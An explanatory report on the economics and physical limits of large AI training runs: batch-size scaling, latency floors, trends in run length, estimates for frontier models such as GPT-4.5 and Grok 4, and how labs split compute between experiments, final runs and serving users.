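How the best batch size grows with the size of a run matters more for frontier training. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) used hundreds of training results to fit a formula that treats the number of updates and the batch size as separate variables. The best batch size grew roughly as the 0.57th power of the amount of data and hardly depended on the size of the model. With ten times as much data, the best batch size is about 3.7 times as large, and the run still needs 2.7 times as many updates. Larger runs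 can therefore use more chips at once, but they also need more updates, one after another.

Schaipp's formula gives a best batch size of about 14 million tokens for the GPT-4 stand-in's 8.4 trillion tokens, which means about 610,000 updates. An older formula from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which Zhou and colleagues quote, gives about 56 million tokens, or about 150,000 updates. Both figures are extrapolated a long way from small models, and the gap between them shows how uncertain the limit is for large runs.

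Better training methods might also move the limit on useful batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compared five *optimizers*, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. One, SOAP, did best with batches of up to 1 million tokens but came third at 2 million, where another, Shampoo, did best. The paper also tested 216 rules for adjusting the settings as the batch grows, and none worked consistently across batch sizes and tasks. A lab that enlarges its batches therefore has to tune the settings again, and a poor result with larger batches may come from bad settings rather than a real limit.

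In one experiment, the researchers switched to a batch 16 times as large partway through training but kept small-batch updates in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, in which the loss changed most sharply. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the damage to performance in the next stretch of training, which hints that a few directions cause much of the problem. If so, a better optimizer may be able to handle them separately and make bigger batches practical.

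### The shortest possible run

Even a lab with unlimited chips would have to wait for each calculation to finish before starting the next. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph turn this into a minimum duration. Each layer in their simplified model has two matrix multiplications, large blocks of arithmetic that many chips can share. The data pass through all the layers and back again, so L layers need 4 × L multiplications in a row. If each takes at least t seconds, including communication, one update takes at least 4 × L × t. A model with N parameters that trains on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of b tokens, needs 20 × N / b updates. Multiplying the two gives

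shortest duration = 80 × N × L × t / b

The paper sets t at 9 microseconds to cover the delays within a chip and between chips. In its tests on an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplications took about 4.5 microseconds. An update of a model with 100 layers takes at least 400t, or 3.6 milliseconds, so the 2.1 million updates of the GPT-4 stand-in take at least 7,560 seconds, or 2.1 hours. A batch of 14 million tokens would reduce the number of updates and lower this minimum to about 37 minutes.

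Real runs take far longer than this floor, partly because nobody has enough chips. Completing 2.1e25 operations in 2.1 hours would take 2.8 million H100s running at their full 16-bit speed, almost twice the capacity of Colossus 2. In practice it would take many more, because each chip would have so little work that it would be idle most of the time.

The multiplications in real runs also take much longer than 9 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each takes 1 to 10 milliseconds on a single chip. They take this long because developers give each chip a large piece of work to keep it busy. Even at 1 millisecond each, the 400 successive multiplications in one update take 0.4 seconds, so 2.1 million updates take almost ten days. A lab could go faster by giving each chip smaller pieces, but it would have to pay for more idle time, and few labs have a reason to pay that much for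 speed alone.

Data stops reaching chips fast enough to keep them busy long before latency becomes a problem. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that above about 2e28 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute used to train GPT-4, utilization in a three-month run on H100s falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Above about 2e31 FLOP, latency makes a three-month run impossible with any number of chips. Both limits depend heavily on batch size. If the best batch size grows as fast as DeepSeek's formula implies, efficiency holds up to about 3e33 FLOP. Cost would limit runs first, since a run of 1e30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the chip rental prices of September 2024.

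Smaller runs also can't be shortened without limit. In the paper's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the time available. A GPT-4-scale run is about 950 times smaller than 2e28 FLOP, so it reaches the limit in about one thirty-first of the time, or roughly three days, on about 210,000 H100s at 40% utilization. The limits on run size could be off by a factor of 10 to 100, so the three-day estimate could be off by a factor of 3 to 10.

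Newer hardware should allow shorter runs. The calculation assumes groups of eight H100s, with fast links inside each group and slower links between groups. With fast links across many more chips, as in Nvidia's recent racks, latency becomes the tighter constraint, and an efficient GPT-4-scale run could take about six hours. Physical limits therefore don't rule out the eight to twelve hours calculated earlier for all of Colossus 2, but the software would have to complete an update every 14 to 21 milliseconds and lose almost no time to anything else.

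### Failures and links between sites

Hardware failures take up some of that time, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave them out of their model. In an ordinary run, all the chips contribute to every update, so one broken chip can stop the rest. The software then has to reload a saved copy of the AI model and repeat the work done since the last save.

Chip failures also limit how short a run can be. A GPT-4-scale run takes 25,000 H100s about 25 days, or 625,000 chip-days. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip fails once in ten years on average and that each failure stops the whole cluster for ten minutes. The run will have about 170 failures, however many chips share the work, and lose about 28 hours. That adds 5% to a run of 25 days. With a million chips, the computation would take only 15 hours, but the interruptions would still add 28. A lab with that many chips would need software that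 lets the others keep working when one fails. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the problem to be "nontrivial but likely manageable".

Labs can also find more chips by combining several sites, but distance adds delay. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber, while a message between machines in the same cluster takes about 1 microsecond. Tensor parallelism needs an exchange at every layer, so the delay rules it out between distant sites. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per update. A round trip of 10 milliseconds hardly matters when an update takes 3.9 seconds, as in the original run, but it would take up most of a 14-millisecond update.

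The volume of data is a bigger obstacle for slower runs. Two sites that each hold a copy of the GPT-4 stand-in have to send each other about 840 gigabytes per update, at 16 bits per parameter. To do that within 3.9 seconds, they need a link that carries 1.7 terabits per second in each direction. A method called DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each group of chips make many updates on its own before the groups combine their results. With one exchange every 32 updates, the average traffic in each direction would fall to about 54 gigabits per second.

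The evidence on how this affects the model is mixed. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) tried DiLoCo with 32 updates between exchanges, hoping to combine the benefits of small and large batches. The method did not consistently improve the loss, though it raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The models were far too small to show how the method would work across data centers at frontier scale.

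### When time is scarcer than chips

Min mainly considers a lab that has plenty of chips but runs out of new text. The lab then has to train on the same text many times, and the model may start to memorize it. Small batches help prevent this, probably because their noisier gradients make exact memorization harder, but they also make the run much longer.

Min trained models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters on fixed datasets of up to 3 billion tokens, and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data for each batch size. For the largest model and a dataset of 1 billion tokens, the best batch size was about 262,000 tokens. A batch eight times as large raised the loss from 2.977 to 3.124. Batches smaller than the best size also did worse.

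Because a small batch gives fewer chips something to do, Min treats chips and time as separate budgets. This gives four situations:

- A lab with unlimited chips and time can use whichever batch gives the best model.
- A lab with few chips but unlimited time can train the same model by processing each batch in several portions, one after another.
- A lab with unlimited chips but a deadline has to enlarge the batch, which can make the model worse, or split the model over more chips, which adds communication.
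- A lab that is short of both has to choose the batch size, the number of passes and the arrangement of chips together.

A lab with a deadline does not always get a better model by using more chips. When training time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was limited to the equivalent of 8,000 updates, a large batch on 64 chips gave the best result. When the limit was four times as long, a small batch on 16 chips did better than larger batches on more chips.

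To show how severe the time limit could become, Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text. Under the formula, training would take 214 passes through the text in batches of about 6.3 million tokens. The resulting 340 million updates, at 2.1 seconds each on 6,144 H100s, would take 22.6 years.

Min presents the 22.6-year figure as an illustration, not a forecast. It is the time needed to get almost all the improvement the text can provide, and it is based on models at most one forty-seventh as large. A lab could also speed up each update. In Min's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, using eight times as many chips made updates 3.75 times as fast, which would cut the time to about six years. Adding more chips beyond that did not make updates any faster.

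The whole run requires about 9e26 FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in two to three weeks at the utilization assumed earlier. Almost all of the 22.6 years therefore comes from having to make hundreds of millions of updates one after another, with batches too small to use all of a large site's computing capacity.

### Waiting for answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a delay that pretraining does not have. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a document at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to generate its own answers one token at a time, and the software usually has to wait for a complete answer before grading it. At 50 tokens per second, a 16,000-token answer takes more than five minutes. More chips can generate more answers at the same time, but they do little to speed up a single long one.

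Producing many answers at once is efficient because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and it can use a single read for many answers. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese company Tencent in which collecting 256 answers took 39 seconds and collecting 1,024 on the same hardware took 68 seconds.

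They then tested whether bigger batches shorten the whole run. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on math problems, with eight answers to each problem, until it scored about 77% on problems from the AIME, an American math competition. They kept the hardware the same throughout and raised the learning rate along with the batch size.

| Problems per update | Updates | Answers used | Hours |
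|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,610 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,610 | 14.0 |

Up to 1,024 problems per update, the model learned as much from each answer as it did with smaller batches, and faster generation cut training time by 29%. Above that size, the model needed 1.6 times as many answers, and training took longer than with the smallest batch in the table. The exact increase is uncertain because the team tested the model only at intervals, and the runs with the two largest batches had already passed the target by the test used for the comparison. Tuning also affected training time. With 256 problems per update, training took 16.9 hours instead of 9.5 when the learning rate was left unchanged.

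These gains came from producing more answers at once. That doesn't shorten a single attempt, which can take a long time when a model is learning to carry out large programming projects. If an attempt takes six hours and each update has to wait for new attempts, 100 updates take 25 days, however many chips the lab has.

Developers can avoid some of the waiting by letting the model continue with unfinished answers while training goes on, as Li and colleagues did. This keeps the chips busy, but an older version of the model will have written part of each long answer. The longer the answer, the more outdated it is by the time the model can learn from it.

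## Why have the largest runs grown longer?

AI companies have used their faster clusters to train bigger models, and the computation needed for the largest runs has grown faster than the clusters' speed. From 2020 on, training time for frontier language models rose about 1.4-fold a year. Runs have an upper limit of roughly nine months, because chips and methods improve fast enough that a lab planning a longer run would do better to start later with better tools. The few figures available for 2025 and 2026 suggest that runs may have stopped getting longer well before reaching that limit.

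### Bigger models on faster clusters

Epoch AI measured the trend in 38 language models, each among the five largest by training compute when it was published. Using a log-linear fit, it estimated that their training times grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5.

A separate analysis by Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors:

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the total growth |
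|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |

More and faster chips made training clusters about 2.4 times faster each year, while the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year. Better utilization may explain a little of the difference (about 1.1-fold a year, estimated from only 22 models), but most of it came from longer runs.

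Figures for recent years give a similar answer. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. An estimate in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum discussion, puts the biggest training clusters at 7e18 FLOP/s in 2022, 1e20 in 2024 and 1e21 in 2026, which is growth of about 3.5-fold a year. Dividing 5 by 3.5 gives growth in run length of about 1.4-fold a year. Both rates are rough, so the exact match with the earlier figure is partly luck.

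Labs preferred bigger runs to faster ones because more training compute had reliably produced better models. Time was also the easiest input to increase. A lab that already has a cluster can double the size of a run by letting it continue for twice as long, without buying more chips. However, this delays the model's release and keeps the cluster from being used for other work. These drawbacks were small when runs took days. But at a growth rate of 1.53-fold a year, a five-day run in 2018 becomes a 100-day run in 2025, and another seven years of the same growth would bring it to more than five years.

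### The case for starting later

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) considered a lab that wants to get as much computation as possible out of its budget by a fixed date. Starting early gives the lab more time to train, but waiting lets it buy better chips and use better methods. A late starter can therefore overtake a project that has been running for years. The forum discussion of the paper raised a parallel with the human genome, where the company Celera began eight years after the public project, used a faster method, and finished a first draft at about the same time.

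Suppose that the lab's tools improve at a steady rate g, and that the lab uses whatever tools exist when it starts. If it starts at time S and has to finish by time T, then

useful computation ∝ e^(g × S) × (T − S)

The first part is the quality of the tools at the start, and the second is the length of the run. "Useful" means that doubling the efficiency of the methods counts the same as doubling the number of operations. Delaying the start by a small amount d improves the tools by a fraction g × d and shortens the run by a fraction d / (T − S). Waiting pays as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and the two are equal when

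T − S = 1 / g

The formula uses continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and that the computation a dollar of hardware buys grows 1.35-fold. The logarithms are 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to a g of 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the growth rates, Epoch gives a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

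If only hardware were improving, training runs could be far longer. Sevilla and colleagues used a hardware growth rate of 0.281, or about 1.32-fold a year, which gives a maximum run length of 43 months. The newer figure of 1.35-fold a year gives 40 months. Almost all the pressure to keep runs short therefore comes from better algorithms.

The formula gives a best length, but not how much a lab loses by missing it. With Epoch's rates, the loss is small over a wide range:

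| Length of the run in months | Quality of the tools, compared with those at the deadline | Length × quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 6 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 8.6 | 37% | 3.2 |
| 12 | 25% | 3.0 |
| 18 | 12% | 2.2 |

Runs of six months and a full year both achieve 94% of the maximum, and even a four-month run achieves 80%. A lab with any other reason to finish early, such as a competitor about to release a model, loses little by stopping months before the theoretically optimal length.

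### How well do the assumptions hold?

In its simplest form, the argument assumes that

- the lab has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline;
- it buys its chips at the start and does not rent them;
- it cannot upgrade its chips or methods during the run;
- progress is smooth and predictable.

Sevilla and colleagues worked through several alternatives using the growth rates of the time, which were 1.32-fold a year for hardware, 1.7-fold for algorithms and 2.8-fold for budgets.

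| What improves while the lab waits | Can it add chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, budget and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, budget and algorithms | No | 6.5 months |

If a lab cannot add chips after a training run starts, a growing budget is a strong reason to wait, since next year's money will buy a much bigger cluster. If it can add them, it can start with what it has and connect new chips as they arrive. Epoch AI considers this possible with some engineering effort, so it leaves budgets out of its 8.6-month estimate.

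That shortcut probably makes the estimate a little too long. The 10.2-month case, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, shows that a growing budget still matters when the methods are fixed from the start. In that case, most of the chips arrive late in the run, and all of them use the old methods. With Epoch's newer rates for hardware and algorithms, and the same budget growth, the equation for this case gives six to seven months.

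But methods can change during a run. Commenters in the forum discussion pointed out that labs regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from a copy with new hardware or an improved learning method. If a lab could carry every improvement into a run already under way, it would have no reason to wait. Some changes are easy, like a new learning rate or a better selection of text, while a new model design may mean starting again. The limit therefore depends on how much of the 3-fold yearly progress comes from changes a lab can make mid-run, which nobody has measured.

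Renting chips favors shorter runs, because a lab can wait for the best chips and then use many of them for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model does not apply to small runs on rented hardware. But the largest runs need a large share of all available chips, so no lab can rent enough for just a few weeks. A lab that buys its chips can also use them for something else after the run, so starting late on a large cluster costs less than the model assumes.

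Few labs plan for a fixed deadline years ahead, but Sevilla and colleagues reply that the argument still holds because many labs start runs at different times. In any given quarter, the new model trained with the most compute will come from the lab whose run was closest to the best length. This reasoning depends on labs having similar resources. Because missing the best length reduces compute only slightly, a lab with 25% more chips and a four-month run does as well as one with a perfectly timed run.

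In 2023 a group of students working with Epoch's researchers compared the model with 95 training runs. The longest had taken six months, which ruled out the strictest version of the limit (5.4 months, with an updated rate for algorithms) but none of the others. The model described developers' behavior poorly. It assumes that they buy the most cost-effective chips available at the start, but the average run used a type of chip that was about two and a half years old. Longer runs also didn't use worse hardware than shorter ones from the same year, as the trade-off between starting early and waiting would imply they should. New chips come out every year or two, so delaying a run by a few weeks usually brings no better hardware.

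Epoch's researchers still defend the argument as an upper limit. In their view, developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. A developer who cares about speed as well as cost will choose a shorter run than the formula gives, so runs of three to six months are consistent with an upper limit of about a year. They are also consistent with many other explanations. The argument helps explain why runs of several years are unlikely, but it is little help in predicting whether the next one will take three months or seven.

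### How long recent runs took

Epoch estimates that training times will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The table compares the known runs with the lengths expected at earlier dates, calculated by working backward from May 2027 and assuming growth of 1.4-fold a year.

| Model | Release | FLOP | Days | Trend in days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
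| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 90–100 | 64 | Estimated, from leaks |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | up to 90 | 101 | Size from disclosed design; length estimated |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 3e24 | about 58 | | Chip-hours disclosed; the rest calculated |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 1.0e26–4.7e26 | 90–165 | 123 | Length estimated; size calculated |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 51–103 | 141 | Size estimated; length calculated |
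| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | 5.5e22 | 23 | | Disclosed; pretraining only |
| Grok model with 10 trillion parameters | not released | unknown | about 60 | over 190 | Elon Musk's statement; pretraining only |

DeepSeek-V3 and EngGPT2 are too far below frontier scale to show the trend, but the table includes them because their developers published details that the big American labs keep secret. DeepSeek's report gives 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training, a figure quoted in an example in *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on checking AI-written research. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links. That many chip-hours would keep 2,000 chips busy for 58 days. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 A100s, and another week on 64 of them for a later stage. Its pretraining used about one 380th as much computation as GPT-4's but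 still took about a quarter as long, because it ran on a small cluster.

Epoch AI thinks the GPT-4.5 training run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The size in the table is calculated from that length and Epoch's estimate of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, assuming 16-bit precision and one-third utilization. An older Epoch AI list gives only 6.4e25 FLOP, which is almost certainly too low because it would mean a utilization of 21% at the bottom of the range and less than 5% at the top.

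Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, but does not say how long it lasted. The training would take 103 days on the 100,000 H100s that xAI's Colossus 1 site had in late 2024, or 51 days on the 200,000 H100-equivalents it had in February 2025. The estimate may also cover more than one run. At the launch, xAI presented Grok 4 as having the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3 and much more reinforcement learning, so it may have built Grok 4 on top of Grok 3.

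The only 2026 figure for a frontier run comes from Musk. According to the blogger alby13 (2026), he said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once and that pretraining the largest, with 10 trillion parameters, would take about two months. That is less than a third of the length the trend implies for mid-2026.

Training times stayed close to the trend up to GPT-4.5, but no known run since then has continued its rise. A handful of estimates cannot prove that the trend has ended, especially as Musk's figure is a plan announced in a social media post. Still, shorter runs make sense when clusters are growing quickly. At one-third utilization, a cluster with a peak of 1e21 FLOP/s can perform 1.3e27 operations in 45 days, which is more than twice Grok 4's total in half the time GPT-4 took. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a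 far larger run of 5e28 FLOP, which would still take only about 100 days on a network of data centers using 10 gigawatts.

Some of the lengthening may also have shifted to post-training. Musk's two-month figure covers only pretraining, and a long stage of reinforcement learning could follow. The start and end of training are also becoming hard to define. Nesov (2026) guesses in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* that OpenAI built both its reasoning model o3 and the later GPT-5.1 on the pretrained model behind GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. If so, OpenAI kept training that model on and off for more than a year after first releasing it.

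If runs have stopped getting longer, training compute will grow more slowly unless labs add chips faster. At a constant run length, growth would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

### Why GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5

Until GPT-5, each new generation in OpenAI's GPT series used more training compute than the last, with about a 100-fold increase for each whole-number step. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods for training reasoning models.

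With these methods, a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Epoch illustrates the savings by supposing, in round numbers, that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the same $2 million went into the new kind of post-training, pretraining could cost $20 million, and the total would fall from $202 million to $22 million. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between tests.

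This explains why OpenAI could use less, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, which might have produced an even better model. Epoch says OpenAI did not have time. Reinforcement learning is slow on a large model, and getting it right takes many trial runs and carefully designed tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore post-trained a smaller model as much as it could.

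A shortage of chips also contributed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, estimates in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Another 100-fold increase in training compute from GPT-4 would have taken around 800,000 H100s for months. Even a run half that size, at 1e27 FLOP, would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. At one-third utilization, finishing it in 90 days takes about 390,000 H100s, which would have left OpenAI few chips for serving customers and running experiments. Josh You says that tying up half the company's GPUs for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

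The explanation is plausible, though it rests on outside estimates of both models. It also shows that a lab's biggest run does not always produce its best model. Epoch notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while the compute used in the very largest runs grew much faster.

Epoch expected GPT-6 to be trained with more computation than GPT-4.5, because post-training could not keep growing tenfold every four months for much longer than another year. By then, post-training would use about as much computation as pretraining, and any further growth would enlarge the whole run. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the forecast is hard to check without a published figure for the size of its training run.

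### The largest known run

Epoch AI's summary of key findings, which links to data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. It puts the run at about 5e26 FLOP, some 24 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

Grok 4's lead is less certain than it appears from the figure. To perform 5e26 operations in 246 million H100-hours, the chips would have to average 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above Epoch AI's usual range of 30% to 50%. Training partly at 8 bits could explain the high average, or the true total could be below 5e26. At one-third utilization, the same chip-hours give 2.9e26 operations, well within the range calculated above for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements about the training were often vague.

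At 5-fold growth a year, the largest training run should have reached 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026. Few sites could have completed a run of that size in time. The largest site in March 2026, New Carlisle in Indiana, would have had to devote its entire capacity to the run for about 127 days, at one-third utilization. A run of 1e27 FLOP was much more practical, since it would have taken 51 days at the same site, but one was not expected until 2027. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will pass 1e27 FLOP before June 2027. Either a developer's statement or an estimate by Epoch will count, since the developer may never publish a number.

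Two training runs may already have been larger than Grok 4's. One is the run for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Nesov suggests a size of 1.3e27 FLOP but has no direct evidence about the run. The figure is based on how large a model 2026 hardware could train and serve at a reasonable speed.

The other candidate is the 10-trillion-parameter Grok. In April 2026 Colossus 2 had about 556,000 H100-equivalents. Two months of training on the whole site, at 16-bit precision and one-third utilization, would use 9.5e26 FLOP, nearly twice Grok 4's total. But seven models were sharing the site, and with half of its capacity the run would be no bigger than Grok 4's. The site doubled in size in June, which could have given the run more compute if it was still going.

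At the end of 2025, Musk's company planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. It was still unreleased in early December 2026, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Musk has not said whether Grok 5 will be the 10-trillion-parameter model or one with 6 trillion. He said in December that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running the models, three or four times as long as the pretraining he described in April.

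## How many large experiments can a lab run?

At the end of 2025, the chips OpenAI used for research could have completed about 35 GPT-4-scale runs a month, but only one or two runs as large as the biggest known at the time. Labs use most of this compute for experiments, data generation and models they never release. In 2024, the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took about a tenth of its research spending. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, the number of GPT-4-scale runs that OpenAI's whole fleet could complete in a month grew 17-fold, while the number of runs as large as the biggest known at each date hardly changed.

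### What labs use experiments for

Researchers usually can't work out on paper whether a change to the training method will produce a better model. They have to train one model with the change and another without it. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, however many they have.

Most tests can be small. Training a model with 300 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.1e19 FLOP. Eight H100s can do that in a little over an hour at one-third utilization, so one researcher can try dozens of variants in a week. But Magic found that many changes that help a tiny model do nothing for a big one.

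Labs therefore test promising changes on increasingly large models. At each size, they compare models trained with and without the change to see how its advantage varies with size. If a change saves 20% of the computation on a small model and still saves 20% on one a hundred times as large, it is probably worth using in the final run. If the saving has shrunk to 5%, it may well disappear at full size.

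The ladder also helps to predict how good the final model will be. Loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as compute grows, so researchers can fit a curve to the small runs and extend it. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 technical report that it had predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. A run of that size would have taken 25,000 A100s less than a quarter of an hour. Anthropic has a team for this work called Science of Scaling. According to Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team tries to reduce the uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

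The largest experiments are rehearsals for the final run, often called "derisking runs". They test the whole training recipe at a scale where the lab can still tolerate a failure.

One run each at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full size would together use only 11% as much computation as the final run. Experiments use a lot of computation because labs repeat them, especially the larger ones. For example, 1,000 runs at a thousandth of full size use as much computation as one final run, 300 at a hundredth use as much as three, and 50 at a tenth use as much as five. A lab that did all of these would spend nine times as much computation on experiments as on the final run.

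Labs also use research compute for work other than experiments. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) mention generating synthetic data, which is training material written by an existing model, and training models that the company never releases.

### The share that goes to final runs

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the best evidence combines financial figures with outside estimates of individual training runs. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending.

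| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A final run here includes both pretraining and post-training. Because companies pay for a model's training some months before its release, the comparison matches each period of spending with the models released about a quarter later. For most models, the cost comes from the estimated size of the run:

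cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilization of 15% to 35% in pretraining. They assumed lower utilization for reinforcement learning, which the article gives as 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In each round, they used the same price and utilization for every model, so errors in these two numbers could not cancel out across models.

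The OpenAI figure is based on press reports about documents for investors. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training in 2024 and another $1 billion on research, with the research bill spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed that "several" meant two, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and the total $5 billion. This assumption doesn't change the result much. If the bill wasn't spread at all, the total would be $4 billion and final runs would account for 12% of it. If it was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%. The documents dated from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

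GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the money OpenAI spent on final runs, and its cost is very uncertain. Epoch's ranges for the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per chip-hour give a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, or 3% to 24% of the research total. Both ends are unlikely because all three inputs would have to be at their extremes together. GPT-4o cost much less, an estimated $17 million to $84 million, based on Epoch's range of 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP and assuming one-third utilization and $2 per chip-hour.

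MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost $18 million to train (range $5 million to $51 million). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%). This is a lower bound, because the calculation removes the final Hailuo runs but leaves the Hailuo experiments in the total. The total is also uncertain, since Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. Z.ai's total covers only the compute it bought from other companies, not its own hardware, so its true share of final runs may be below 12.3%.

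These figures are all shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed. During experiments, chips often sit idle while researchers fix bugs, restart failed jobs or decide what to try next, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the chips busy. If final runs achieved 40% utilization and everything else 20%, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the operations.

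Estimates of OpenAI's hardware also suggest that 10% is low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If growth was steady, the average over 2024 was 214,000. About 74% of OpenAI's compute spending that year went to research, which would mean research used 1.4 billion chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the $480 million for final runs bought 240 million chip-hours, or 17% of that total. The two methods disagree because 1.4 billion chip-hours at $2 would cost $2.8 billion, not $5 billion. OpenAI may have paid more than $2 on average, or it may have had more chips than Epoch estimates. Either way, final runs took a minority of the compute.

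If most research compute goes to finding out what works, a company that can copy other labs' findings should need fewer experiments. It can learn from publications and rumors, or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Final runs should then make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai also trails the leading labs, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. That seems right, especially since Hailuo could account for all of the difference in MiniMax's share.

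### Research and customers compete for the same chips

Before running experiments, a lab has to decide how much of its compute to keep for research. The available figures for that share vary widely.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | | | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
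| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The numbers for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. Those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports, and Epoch AI derived Anthropic's cost of serving users from its reported revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%. OpenAI's 2024 figure excludes the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

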